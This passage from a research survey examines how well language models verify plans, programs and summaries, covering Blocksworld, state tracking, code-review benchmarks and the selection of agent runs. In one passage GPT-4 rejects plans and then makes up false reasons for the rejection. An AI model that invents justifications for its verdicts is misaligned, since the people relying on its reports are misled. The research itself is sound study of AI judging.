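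Self-critique added 1.4 points with the vaguest instructions and 23.8 with the fullest. The model, its training and the formal check were the same in every row, so neither exposure during training nor the ability to solve can explain the difference. More likely, Gemini could carry out the check but usually did not unless the prompt spelled it out. The vaguest prompt also averaged only 1.7 rounds per problem, which suggests that the judge accepted most wrong plans early. Even with full instructions, its main error was accepting wrong plans, and it very rarely rejected correct ones. Tracking the blocks correctly as they move is a separate difficulty, which the instruction to write down each state may have eased.

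On a similar disguised version, self-critique raised accuracy from 22.3% to 37.8%, the same accuracy a sound verifier would have produced. This weakens the case that unfamiliar words prevent models from judging plans, but only slightly, because accepting a wrong plan doesn't lower a system's accuracy if it would never have solved the problem anyway. A system can therefore match the sound verifier's score even if its judge accepts many wrong plans.

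By late 2025, GPT-5 could judge ordinary plans almost perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a simplified plan-checking task from PlanBench, the benchmark that had supplied the Blocksworld problems for the GPT-4 study. GPT-5, on its low reasoning setting, was right 99.6% of the time. It rejected 0.35% of correct plans and accepted about 0.5% of wrong ones. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time. It rejected 32% of correct plans, which accounted for almost all its errors.

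These two judges differ much less when they act as filters. About 57.6% of all the plans were correct, compared with 97.0% of those GPT-4o accepted and 99.65% of those GPT-5 accepted, so the verifier gains are 39 and 42 points. GPT-4o would mainly have needed more plans to choose from.

Ramani and colleagues also had each model translate the plan into a formal description for a separate checking program. Even a sound checking program can give the wrong verdict if the description is wrong, and this method was less accurate than asking the model for a verdict directly. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 95.9%, not counting the 6.9% of cases in which the program could not reach a verdict, and GPT-4o's fell to 52.1%.

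GPT-5's near-perfect score disproves the claim that language models cannot check plans, but it fits all three accounts. GPT-5 may execute the check reliably, may have seen many similar checks in training, or may be able to solve these problems. Ramani and colleagues did not report disguised plans separately or ask the models to judge their own plans, so their results do not show whether newer models still have trouble with unfamiliar wording and their own mistakes, which were GPT-4's two worst weaknesses.

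## Following changing states: is this why plan checking fails?

Each action in a plan changes the state that the next action starts from, whereas a Sudoku grid or a graph coloring stays the same while a judge checks it. A judge that loses track of the state, such as where each block is, can reach the wrong verdict even if it knows every rule. This may be why models have trouble checking plans. Self-critique helped Gemini 1.5 Pro far more when the prompt told it to write down the state after every action, though that prompt also gave instructions for the rest of the check.

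### Checking a plan by hand

To check a plan, a judge starts from the initial state and goes through the actions in order. For each action, it looks up the conditions the action requires (its preconditions), tests whether the current state meets them, and updates the state with the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the state meets the goal.

Take the Blocksworld puzzle from the previous section, with red on blue, yellow on orange, and the goal of getting orange onto red. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. The plan this time has a fault:

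| Action | Preconditions | Met? | State afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take yellow off orange | yellow on orange, yellow clear, hand empty | yes | hand holds yellow; red on blue; orange on the table |
| Stack yellow on red | hand holds yellow, red clear | yes | yellow on red on blue; orange on the table; hand empty |
| Pick up orange | orange on the table, orange clear, hand empty | yes | hand holds orange; yellow on red on blue |
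| Stack orange on red | hand holds orange, red clear | no, yellow is on red | |

The last action is the same as in the correct plan, and red was clear at the start. A judge that did not keep track of where yellow went would accept this plan, which appears to end with orange on red.

### How slips add up

If a judge handles each action correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of handling 20 actions without an error is 0.98^20, or about 67%. For 50 actions, the chance falls to about 36%. To have a 95% chance of handling all 20 actions correctly, it would need about 99.74% accuracy on each.

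The same arithmetic applied to the lines of a graph coloring, but a misread line there spoils only one comparison, while a wrong state can spoil every later test. If the judge misplaces a block at the fifth of 20 actions, and each later test has a one-in-ten chance of depending on that block, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 remaining tests goes wrong. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) traces a similar failure in a model's plan for a grid world. The plan first went wrong at action 13 of 23. The model could not find out that a cell was occupied, and the plan repeated the same action eight more times.

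Slips of this kind should mostly cause false rejections, because an imagined obstacle changes the verdict on a correct plan but not on one that is already faulty. Almost all of GPT-4o's errors in the PlanBench test were false rejections, which fits this pattern. GPT-4 fits less well, because it accepted faulty Blocksworld plans slightly more often than it rejected correct ones. To accept a faulty plan, a judge has to miss the fault, either by losing track of the fact that exposes it or by never testing the faulty action.

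### What a transformer can track in one pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can gather information from earlier positions, and all positions do this at the same time. A model with 50 layers therefore does this 50 times before it writes its next token (a word or part of a word), however many actions the plan has.

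Researchers study the resulting limits with shuffling problems, such as stating the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of rearrangements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) explain in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that this task matters because a 1986 result by Barrington shows that many other tracking problems can be converted into it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) explains that a standard mathematical model of the transformer can solve only problems in TC0, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle. Shuffling five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, which researchers believe but have not proved, no such transformer can follow five cups through lists of every length in one pass.

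Written reasoning gets around this limit. After each token, the model makes another pass with that token as part of its input. If it writes down the order of the cups after every rearrangement, it only has to apply one rearrangement at a time to the order it just wrote, and the number of passes grows with the length of the list. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) studies this effect formally. A judge that must answer yes or no immediately can't use this method. Errors can still compound when a judge writes out each state, because it may copy a block into the wrong place.

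Li and colleagues also studied how transformers track shuffles without writing anything down. They trained models to predict the order after each rearrangement, then tested which internal activations carried information about it. The models consistently learned one of two methods, neither of which handles the rearrangements one at a time. In the first, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of the list, so the length covered doubles from layer to layer. Sixteen rearrangements take four layers and 1,024 take ten. In the second, the model first computes whether the whole list amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then identifies the correct order among the rest by combining stretches in a similar way.

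Chance largely determined which method a model learned, and the method sometimes made a large difference to its accuracy on long lists. A model that relies on doubling would also run out of layers on a long enough list, which is one way it could check short plans well and long ones badly.

### Why Blocksworld should be easier than the cups

These limits do not apply to every kind of plan. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls a planning domain *well-formed* if every action actually changes each fact listed as one of its effects. A judge can then check whether a fact holds by counting, without reconstructing the states in between.

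Blocksworld is well-formed. A count can track whether red is clear in the plan above. It starts at 1 because red is clear at the beginning. It falls by 1 whenever an action puts a block on red or lifts red, and rises by 1 whenever an action takes a block off red or puts red down. Stacking yellow on red brings the count to 0, so the fourth action is impossible. A transformer can do this kind of counting across a whole plan in one pass. Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealized model of training, a transformer that learns from short plans in a well-formed domain will also check longer plans correctly, even when they involve more objects.

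Counting fails when an action may change nothing. In a domain called Colors, one action adds balls of a given color to a bag and another removes all the balls of that color. After three additions of red and one removal, the bag contains no red, although additions outnumber removals by two. The judge has to find the last action that affected red. The game Lights Out is even harder, because pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off depending on how they were before.

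Sarrof and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers with the design of GPT-2. They trained them to give one-word verdicts on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200:

- In well-formed versions of the domains, accuracy stayed high on the longer plans.
- In the version of Colors that allows redundant actions, accuracy fell as plans got longer. It also fell when the researchers held the length at 100 actions and added more objects.
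- In the ordinary version of Lights Out, accuracy was no better than guessing.

They then rewrote Lights Out so that each action specified the previous condition of every light it affected. Pressing a corner light, which has two neighbours, became eight different actions. This made the game well-formed, and the models generalized perfectly to longer plans. The lights behaved as before, so the improvement came from how the actions were described.

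The theoretical limit on shuffling therefore does not explain GPT-4's errors on Blocksworld. But the positive result applies only to a transformer trained to check plans, and GPT-4 may never have learned to keep these counts.

### One action and whole plans

If state tracking is the main difficulty, models should handle single actions well and whole plans badly. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two across 13 planning domains, including Blocksworld, package delivery and household tasks. Models had to determine whether an action was possible in a given state (applicability), what would be true after an action (progression), and whether a sequence of actions would work (validation). Each type of question had a yes-or-no version and a four-option version, and the models saw two worked examples before reasoning step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers,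 with the yes-or-no score first.

| Model | Applicability | Progression | Validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97 / 89 | 95 / 90 | 62 / 54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95 / 87 | 93 / 94 | 77 / 63 |
| o1-preview | 93 / 95 | 98 / 96 | 90 / 63 |

Compounding errors could account for GPT-4o's scores. If it tests an action correctly 96.9% of the time and updates the state correctly 94.6% of the time, it gets both parts of a step right 91.7% of the time. After eight actions, the chance of no errors is 50%. This estimate is rough, partly because the yes-or-no scores include lucky guesses, but it shows that a model could be good at single actions and poor at plans without any further weakness.

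The scores of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, are harder to explain this way. After a correction for guessing, it scored 80% on yes-or-no validation questions and 51% on those with four options, though it had to follow the states in both. The four options were that the plan contained a meaningless action, contained an impossible one, ran to the end but missed the goal, or worked. o1-preview probably lost many points when it had to decide which kind of fault a plan had.

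*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) removed the answer options. Its validation task replaced one action in a working plan with an impossible one and asked the model to name the first action that could not happen. The best score was 78%, from o1-mini. o1-preview scored 89% at listing everything a single action changed, but no more than 66% at finding the impossible action in a plan. The gap between one step and many therefore remained even when the model did not have to classify the fault.

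*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on the same questions. It used a statistical method from educational testing to identify which tasks drew on the same ability. Applicability, progression and validation fell into one group, and scores on them improved with model size and written reasoning. Scores on a second group of tasks, such as finding a fact that could never become true, barely improved with either. This supports a link between following single actions and checking whole plans, but it does not show that one causes the other.

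Huang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. The comparison favors the probe because it was trained on labelled examples. Even so, some of the models' errors seem to arise when they turn relevant information they already represent into a verdict.

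Training can also remove much of the difficulty. In the 2024 study, Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on eight of the domains. Its yes-or-no validation score rose from 45% to 100% on those domains and from 46% to 80% on the five others. Because the model answered without any written reasoning, its failure before training did not come from a lack of layers, at least on plans of this length. The result fits the exposure account well.

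### The obstacles GPT-4 invented

In their Blocksworld study of GPT-4, Stechly and colleagues report a case in which the model correctly rejected a plan but gave a false reason. The plan stacked the blue block on the red one and then took the yellow block off the orange one. GPT-4 objected that yellow had blue on top of it, but blue was on red, and yellow had nothing on it. The plan actually failed two actions later, when it tried to pick up red from underneath two other blocks. In the next round, GPT-4 tracked the blocks correctly, objecting that orange could not go onto red because blue was already there.

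Their error counts suggest that losing track of blocks was only part of the problem. Two sets of 100 test plans contained only possible actions. The plans in one set were correct, and those in the other stopped short of the goal. If the plans are of similar length, a judge that loses track of the blocks should wrongly report impossible actions about equally often in both sets. GPT-4 rejected only 22 of the correct plans, but it wrongly reported an impossible action in 86 of the unfinished ones. Most likely, it rejected many unfinished plans on some other basis and then made up a reason. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the reason.

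Results on random plans also suggest that difficulty following changing states doesn't fully explain why plan checking fails. GPT-4 gave the correct reason for only two of its 100 rejections. With four blocks, the rules define 32 actions, of which at most four are possible at any moment. If Stechly and colleagues chose each action at random from all 32, at least seven in eight of these plans failed at the first action. Explaining those failures didn't require keeping track of changes, because no block had moved yet.

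Graph coloring is the clearest counterexample. A coloring never changes during the check, but GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct ones. GPT-4 also judged Blocksworld plans less well when the problem was disguised with unfamiliar words. This counts against the hypothesis because the states to track are the same, though the unfamiliar words may make them harder to follow. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested open models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the task was presented. Small models did almost perfectly on the simplest sequences when they resembled an existing benchmark for long texts, but were close to guessing when the same sequences described changes to spreadsheet cells.

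### Reasoning models and longer sequences

The same paper introduces StateBench, which tests four kinds of change to the values of variables. The kinds are, from easiest to hardest in theory, keeping the first value, receiving a new fixed value, increasing by some amount, and swapping values with another variable. Four models from 2026 (GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) had to give the final values. All four did well on the first two kinds, but on increases and swaps their accuracy fell to chance once the sequences reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

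Blocksworld actions resemble the second kind. Stacking a block on the red block makes "the red block is clear" false, whatever happened before, just as assigning a variable a new value erases the old one. A 20-action plan also takes only a few hundred tokens. The sequences that current models fail on are therefore longer and harder to track than the plans GPT-4 misjudged.

Success at writing plans is indirect evidence of state tracking, because a model that loses track of the blocks will soon propose an impossible action. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of problems across four PlanBench datasets without extra tools. One of the datasets was disguised Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had almost always failed. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) bases the claim in its title on plans that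 were all checked by VAL, the same validator used for GPT-4's plans. Together with GPT-5's near-perfect judging of plans, these results suggest that state tracking no longer limits the best models on plans of ordinary length. It could still limit them on very long plans or in domains that resemble Lights Out.

### Measuring the share of errors

An experiment could measure how much state tracking contributes to plan-checking errors by removing the need for it. One group of judges would receive only the initial state, the plan and the goal. A second group would also receive the true state after each action from a simulator, so they would only have to check each action's preconditions and compare the final state with the goal. If the first group misjudged 30% of plans and the second 12%, providing the states would have removed 60% of the errors.

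The extra text might help for other reasons, such as drawing attention to each action, so a third group should receive equally long text that only restates the actions. A fourth group should write out the states itself. Comparing its verdicts with those of judges given the true states would show how much its tracking errors worsen its verdicts. If tracking errors compound, the printed states should help more on longer plans. Running the experiment on both versions of Blocksworld would show whether unfamiliar words interfere with tracking or with applying the rules.

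Researchers could also add a changing state to a task that lacks one. For example, they could describe a series of repaintings that produces a graph coloring instead of showing the judge the finished coloring. Any additional errors would come from following the changes, since the lines and the final colors would be the same. If judges rejected as many correct colorings in both versions, their difficulty would be in comparing the colors at the two ends of each line.

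## Judging programs by reading them

Programs resemble plans in that each step changes values that later steps use. But a plan starts from one known state, while a program must work for every permitted input, and there are usually far too many to try. Whether a program is easier to check than to write depends on what the judge is given. If the judge has good tests, a computer can run them in seconds. A judge with only the program's text must work out what the program does and search for an input that breaks it.

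### A function with one fault

This Python function should return the length of the longest run of consecutive 1s in a list of zeros and ones:

```
def longest_run(bits):
    best = run = 0
    for b in bits:
        if b == 1:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 0
    return best
```

`longest_run` correctly returns 2 for [1, 1, 0, 1] and 0 for an empty list. However, it updates `best` only when it reaches a 0, so it never records a run at the end of the list. For [1, 0, 1, 1] it stores a run of 1, counts up to 2, and then returns 1. The last line should be `return max(best, run)`. The single test `longest_run([1])` is enough to show the fault, because it should return 1 but returns 0.

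A judge could approach this function in three ways:

- *Matching code to a specification* means deciding whether the function does what its description asks, for every list.
- *Predicting one run* means working out the output for a given list, such as 1 for [1, 0, 1, 1].
- *Finding a counterexample* means choosing a list on which the function fails.

A judge can have some of these skills without the others. One judge may trace any list perfectly but never think to try one that ends in a 1. Another may reject the function because the last line looks suspicious, without having an example in mind.

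### Tests as certificates

A failing test proves that a program is wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running the test. Passing tests show only that the program works on those inputs. `longest_run` is wrong on about 7% of random 20-digit lists, so ten random tests would miss the fault nearly half the time.

Widely used tests also accept many wrong programs. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checked the tests in several collections of programming-contest problems. On problems with a single correct output, the tests in the CodeContests collection rejected 76% of wrong programs, and those in an improved version rejected 86%. Adding inputs that an AI agent had designed to break particular programs raised this to 96%.

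*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) examined the programs and tests used in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026). For MBPP, one of the three benchmarks, the released code defined the tests but never called them, so 252 deliberately faulty programs passed. For QuixBugs, another of the benchmarks, the tests did run, but 35 of the 40 faulty programs still passed.

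Model-written tests can also be wrong. *R2E-Gym* (2025), on agents that repair software, describes "toxic" tests that fail correct repairs and pass incorrect ones. These were rare overall but made up to 10% of the tests for some problems.

### Early models and near-miss programs

In 2024, most models were poor at judging code without running it. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied "counterfeits", which are wrong programs that pass some weak check. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of an extended set of tests. The researchers collected programs from three families of open models and gave the judging models equal numbers of correct programs and counterfeits.

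Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they accepted far too many counterfeits. GPT-4 was correct about 80% of the time and had no such bias. In some of its remaining errors, it identified a problem but did not act on it. In one case, it pointed out that a program ignored capital letters, assumed this would not matter, and accepted the program, which failed one of the examples in the problem.

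The models also had trouble predicting what counterfeits would do. Gu and colleagues removed the problem description and asked for a counterfeit's output on one input. When that output was wrong, models other than GPT-4 often gave the output of a correct program instead. GPT-4 sometimes did this too. One function began by returning False if its input contained a closing bracket. Given "()", GPT-4 identified the closing bracket but predicted that the function would continue, as a working bracket checker should.

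This error fits the exposure account well. A model that recognizes a familiar function can predict a correct program's output without following the code, but this shortcut fails on the incorrect programs that a judge most needs to reject.

The solving account fits these results less well. Models were no better at judging programs for problems they could usually solve than for problems they usually got wrong. However, the weaker judges were so close to guessing that there was little accuracy to explain. Models were also no worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models.

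Poor judgments made repair difficult. When Gu and colleagues told the open models only that a program was wrong, the models usually succeeded less often by fixing it than by writing a new one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) traced much of the difficulty to the models' explanations of what was wrong. GPT-4 repaired 1.58 times as many programs with an experienced programmer's explanations as with its own. Weaker models also did better with explanations from a stronger one.

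### Matching code to a specification

Reasoning models judge programs considerably better than models that do not reason at length. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges by giving them a contest problem and two programs, only one of which passed all the tests. Judges that did not reason at length scored below 60%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58%) and a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge (57%). Qwen3-8B, a much smaller reasoning model, scored 71%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82%.

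These models differ in more than whether they reason. Two 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family allow a closer comparison. The one trained for coding scored 59%, and the one trained on another model's written reasoning scored 67%. This suggests reasoning accounts for part of the improvement.

Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Averaged over twelve judges that saw only the code, it was 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gu and colleagues had found no such effect, but they compared programs by weaker models. Jiang and colleagues included a problem only if the model writing the programs had sometimes solved it and sometimes failed, so Gemini's pairs may have come from harder problems. Their results therefore do not separate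 the effect of the problem's difficulty from the effect of how closely the wrong program resembles a right one.

On short programs with more ordinary faults, judges have become very accurate. Jin and Chen had found that models rejected a large share of correct programs, and rejected even more when they had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the labels more thoroughly. These are the false rejection rates:

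| Models and labels | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, labels corrected for further faults | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The lower two rows include Java as well as Python programs, so the steps are only roughly comparable. Still, much of the apparent overstrictness disappeared with newer models, and much of the rest came from programs that were actually wrong. After the stronger tests, Farrag found 79 more faulty programs among those labelled correct. Many failed only on unusual inputs, such as very large integers or negative numbers.

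The newer models accepted only about 1% of faulty programs. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, a judge giving only verdicts would reject about 13, including nearly all of the faulty ones. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because Farrag looked hardest for faults in programs that the judges had rejected. A faulty program that every judge accepted would be more likely to keep its "correct" label.

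Claude Haiku used all three skills when it reviewed a function for finding the greatest common divisor. It traced the call for 35 and 21, showed that the function would then keep calling itself with the same numbers forever, and proposed a fix that passed the tests. Across all models, 93% of the fixes proposed for faulty programs passed.

Telling the judges what the program returned for the examples in its description made little difference. It lowered false rejections by 1.5 points before the final label corrections and by 0.4 points after them, and the smaller change could easily be chance. Such examples seldom include the unusual inputs on which a nearly correct program fails.

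Judges also make mistakes when they don't check the code carefully against the description. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) attributes 37% of false acceptances to wrong behavior that the judge overlooked, such as a missing check for empty values that the description explicitly required. The judges also underrated code written by people compared with code written by models.

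### Longer programs

Judging programs by reading them becomes less reliable as the programs grow. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 C programs, each with a property to check, such as whether the program always stops. Half of the programs had the property in question. The models answered without extended reasoning.

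The models' accuracy on programs that had the property hardly changed with length, but they missed far more violations in longer programs. Qwen3-32B detected 90% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models, detected 92% of violations overall but 78% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

A judge that approves a program unless it notices a fault would produce this pattern. It would rarely reject a correct program, whatever the program's length, but it would accept more faulty ones as the faults became harder to spot. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with graph coloring, where it reported clashes that didn't exist and rejected nearly everything. Under the cost account, judges should be better at showing that a program is wrong than that it is right, but a judge reading the code must first find an input that makes the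 program fail.

One of the C programs repeatedly subtracts 2 from a positive whole number until it reaches 0. This works for even numbers, but an odd number reaches 1, and the next subtraction would take it below zero, so it wraps around to the largest value its type can hold. That value is also odd, so the program never stops. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping but answered that the number would eventually reach 0.

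Bayer and colleagues had a model classify all 1,069 missed violations. In 44% of them, the judge did not identify the input that triggers the fault. In another 27%, it identified the fault but then explained it away, as GPT-4 did with the capital letters.

Training a model on records of how programs fail made it better at detecting violations, which supports the exposure account. The researchers ran a program-analysis tool on unrelated C code and trained Qwen3-8B on about 3,200 of the detailed records it produced. Detection rose from 49% to 67% when the trained model also reasoned before answering. Training alone added 7 points, and reasoning alone added nothing. Training on the same C files without the records made the model worse, so the benefit came from seeing how the programs fail. The trained model confirmed fewer valid programs, because its reasoning more often reached the length limit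 before it answered.

In a large software project, a judge must also find the relevant code. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked models whether two patches (changes to a program) would produce the same test results. The models could search the project and read the tests but not run them. In one case, both patches were meant to print the last two digits of a year. One called `format`, which in Python's built-in version would turn 476 into "0476". But the patched file, part of the web framework Django, defined its own `format`, which expects a date and crashes when given a number. A model that reasoned freely assumed the patch used the built-in version and called the patches equivalent.

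Ugare and Chandra then gave the model a template that required it to trace each test before concluding. This led it to look up `format` and find the problem. On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78% to 89%, though the model took nearly three times as many steps. In about half of the remaining errors on these pairs, the model missed a real difference. On 200 patches written by an AI agent, which the model compared with a known correct patch, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%. As with Gemini's Blocksworld plans, the model could do the check but often did not unless prompted.

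### Predicting one run

Predicting a program's output requires no judgment about what the program should do, so it is a purer test of whether a model can follow code. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 predicted the output for a given input 81% of the time and found an input that would produce a given output 75% of the time. Code Llama 34B scored 46% on predicting outputs and 50% on finding inputs.

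Newer models can follow much longer programs, though not reliably. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) covers 400 cases, mostly from programming contests, each with one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. In one case the same loop runs 5 times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second. GPT-5.6 Sol gave these percentages of correct answers without tools:

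| Prediction | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Values partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Values just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Length may not be the only cause of the decline, since longer runs also involve different values and branches. Models may also reach a final output by recognizing what the program computes, which would explain why they predicted final outputs correctly more often than intermediate values. On a routine from a real software library, the best model was right in only 6 of 120 cases.

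A judge can sometimes avoid tracing a long execution by choosing a small input. For example, `longest_run` fails on a one-element list, which takes only a few steps to work out. The hard part is then choosing the input, but tests of whether a model can predict a program's execution always supply one.

### Finding a counterexample

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 wrong programs from recent programming contests and asked models for a valid input on which each would fail. The programs had passed a median of 17 tests before failing one, and the researchers removed any that random testing could easily break.

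OpenAI's o3-mini found a counterexample for 8.6% of the wrong programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve 48.7% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 found counterexamples for 5.8% and could solve an estimated 44.0%. The wrong programs were a hard sample and the solving rates are estimates, but these facts can't fully explain such a large difference.

Showing the models a correct program barely helped. The success rate of o3-mini rose to 9.3%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell to 4.6%. This is strong evidence that judging doesn't depend mainly on being able to solve the problem. A correct program is much less useful to a judge than an answer key in mathematics, because a wrong program can look nearly identical to a correct one and fail on only one input. Success was also unrelated to the problem's difficulty or to how many tests the wrong program had passed.

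Finding a counterexample is a generation task whose answer a computer can easily check. It is harder than judging whether a program is correct, so a model that scores low on it might still reject incorrect programs.

Later models have done better in a more favorable setting. Shi and colleagues built an agent that could run the incorrect program, calculate with Python and revise its attempts for up to five rounds. With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent found inputs that broke 65% of programs that had passed a weaker set of tests but failed the official ones. Without extended reasoning, the same model broke 24%. Shi and colleagues selected their programs less carefully than Sinha and colleagues did, and also counted crashes and timeouts as failures, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

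### Choosing among agents' runs

Coding agents write programs, run commands and react to the results, and a judge may have to choose among several complete attempts at a task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that an agent performs through the command line. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one agent on the public leaderboard had succeeded, so a perfect judge choosing from all the agents' attempts would have achieved that score.

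Ordinary judges fell well short of this, partly because they gave both attempts the same grade in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues recovered some of the lost information from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible grade:

score = sum over all grades of (grade × probability of that grade)

Suppose a judge gives one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and another attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. Picking the most likely grade ties them at 5, but averaging the grades weighted by their probabilities gives scores of 4.9 and 4.6. Kwok and colleagues also used a scale of 20 grades, repeated each judgment, and graded three aspects of the work separately. Finer grading raised accuracy at choosing between two attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining the three aspects raised it to 78.3%.

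Breaking ties improves accuracy less than the tie rate suggests, because a coin toss would already get half of them right. In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. The ordinary judge picked the successful attempt in 12 of 100 trials and tied in the other 88, so with coin tosses for the ties it would have been right about 56 times. The new scores never tied, and were right 69 times with five grades and 77 times with twenty.

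In the main test, GPT-5.5 attempted each task five times and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the attempts. This raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5%, about 38% of the improvement possible with a perfect judge, which would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among attempts by three models. The attempts it chose were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 84.4% for a perfect judge. Always using the best of the three models would have given 76.8%, so choosing among attempts added only 1.4 percentage points to that.

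A judge in this setting also sees more than the finished code. In the database example, both agents produced faster queries. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared both queries' results, while the other tested its query only on a database it had created. Gemini noticed the difference but described it as minor, which is why its whole-number grades so often tied.

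## Judging summaries and open-ended writing

A computer can test a program by running it and comparing its output with the correct output. There is no similar test for short stories, or for summaries, since a text can have many acceptable summaries. Summaries are easier to study than stories because the judge can check them against the source text.

### What a summary adds and what it leaves out

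A summary is *faithful* if the source supports every claim in it. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) count a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A true claim is still unfaithful if the document does not support it. Researchers call unsupported or contradicted claims hallucinations.

Suppose a local newspaper prints this report:

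The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday after an inspector found cracks in two supports. Repairs will take until March and cost about 400,000 pounds. Buses will use the ring road. Ambulances will take about ten minutes longer to reach the town centre.

A model summarizes it as "The council closed Mill Bridge after floods cracked two of its supports. Repairs will take until March, and buses will use the ring road."

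| Claim in the summary | Text in the source | Supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The council closed the bridge | first sentence | yes |
| Two supports have cracks | first sentence | yes |
| Floods caused the cracks | none | no |
| Repairs will take until March | second sentence | yes |
| Buses will use the ring road | third sentence | yes |

The judge can check each claim in the summary separately, usually against a single sentence of the source. The summary also omits the ambulance delays and the cost, but checking its claims one by one cannot reveal these omissions. To find them, the judge has to go through the source, decide how much each fact matters, and look for it in the summary. Most readers would probably want to know about the ambulance delays, but they might disagree about whether the summary should mention the cost.

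A judge that checks only for unsupported claims will favor very short summaries, because a summary like "The council closed Mill Bridge" can be faithful to its source while omitting most of it. *TrueBrief* (2026) compensates by averaging a faithfulness score with a completeness score. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, tests long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It disqualifies answers that do not fulfil the user's request, then checks the rest for unsupported claims. Models do the judging in both cases, so these corrections work only if the models detect omissions.

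### Flaws that readers missed

In the 2022 study at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues found that most of their models' critiques of summaries pointed out missing content. In one example, a passage about a quiet king ends by giving his name, Minecraft Steve. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

These models were better at choosing between two summaries than at writing one, but they chose less well when they relied on critiques. That drop was about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. It may have occurred because the models detected flaws that they did not articulate. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model may recognize the style of a particular labeller (a person hired to write and rate answers) and have learned that this person's summaries are often flawed. It could then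 mark a summary down without finding anything wrong with it.

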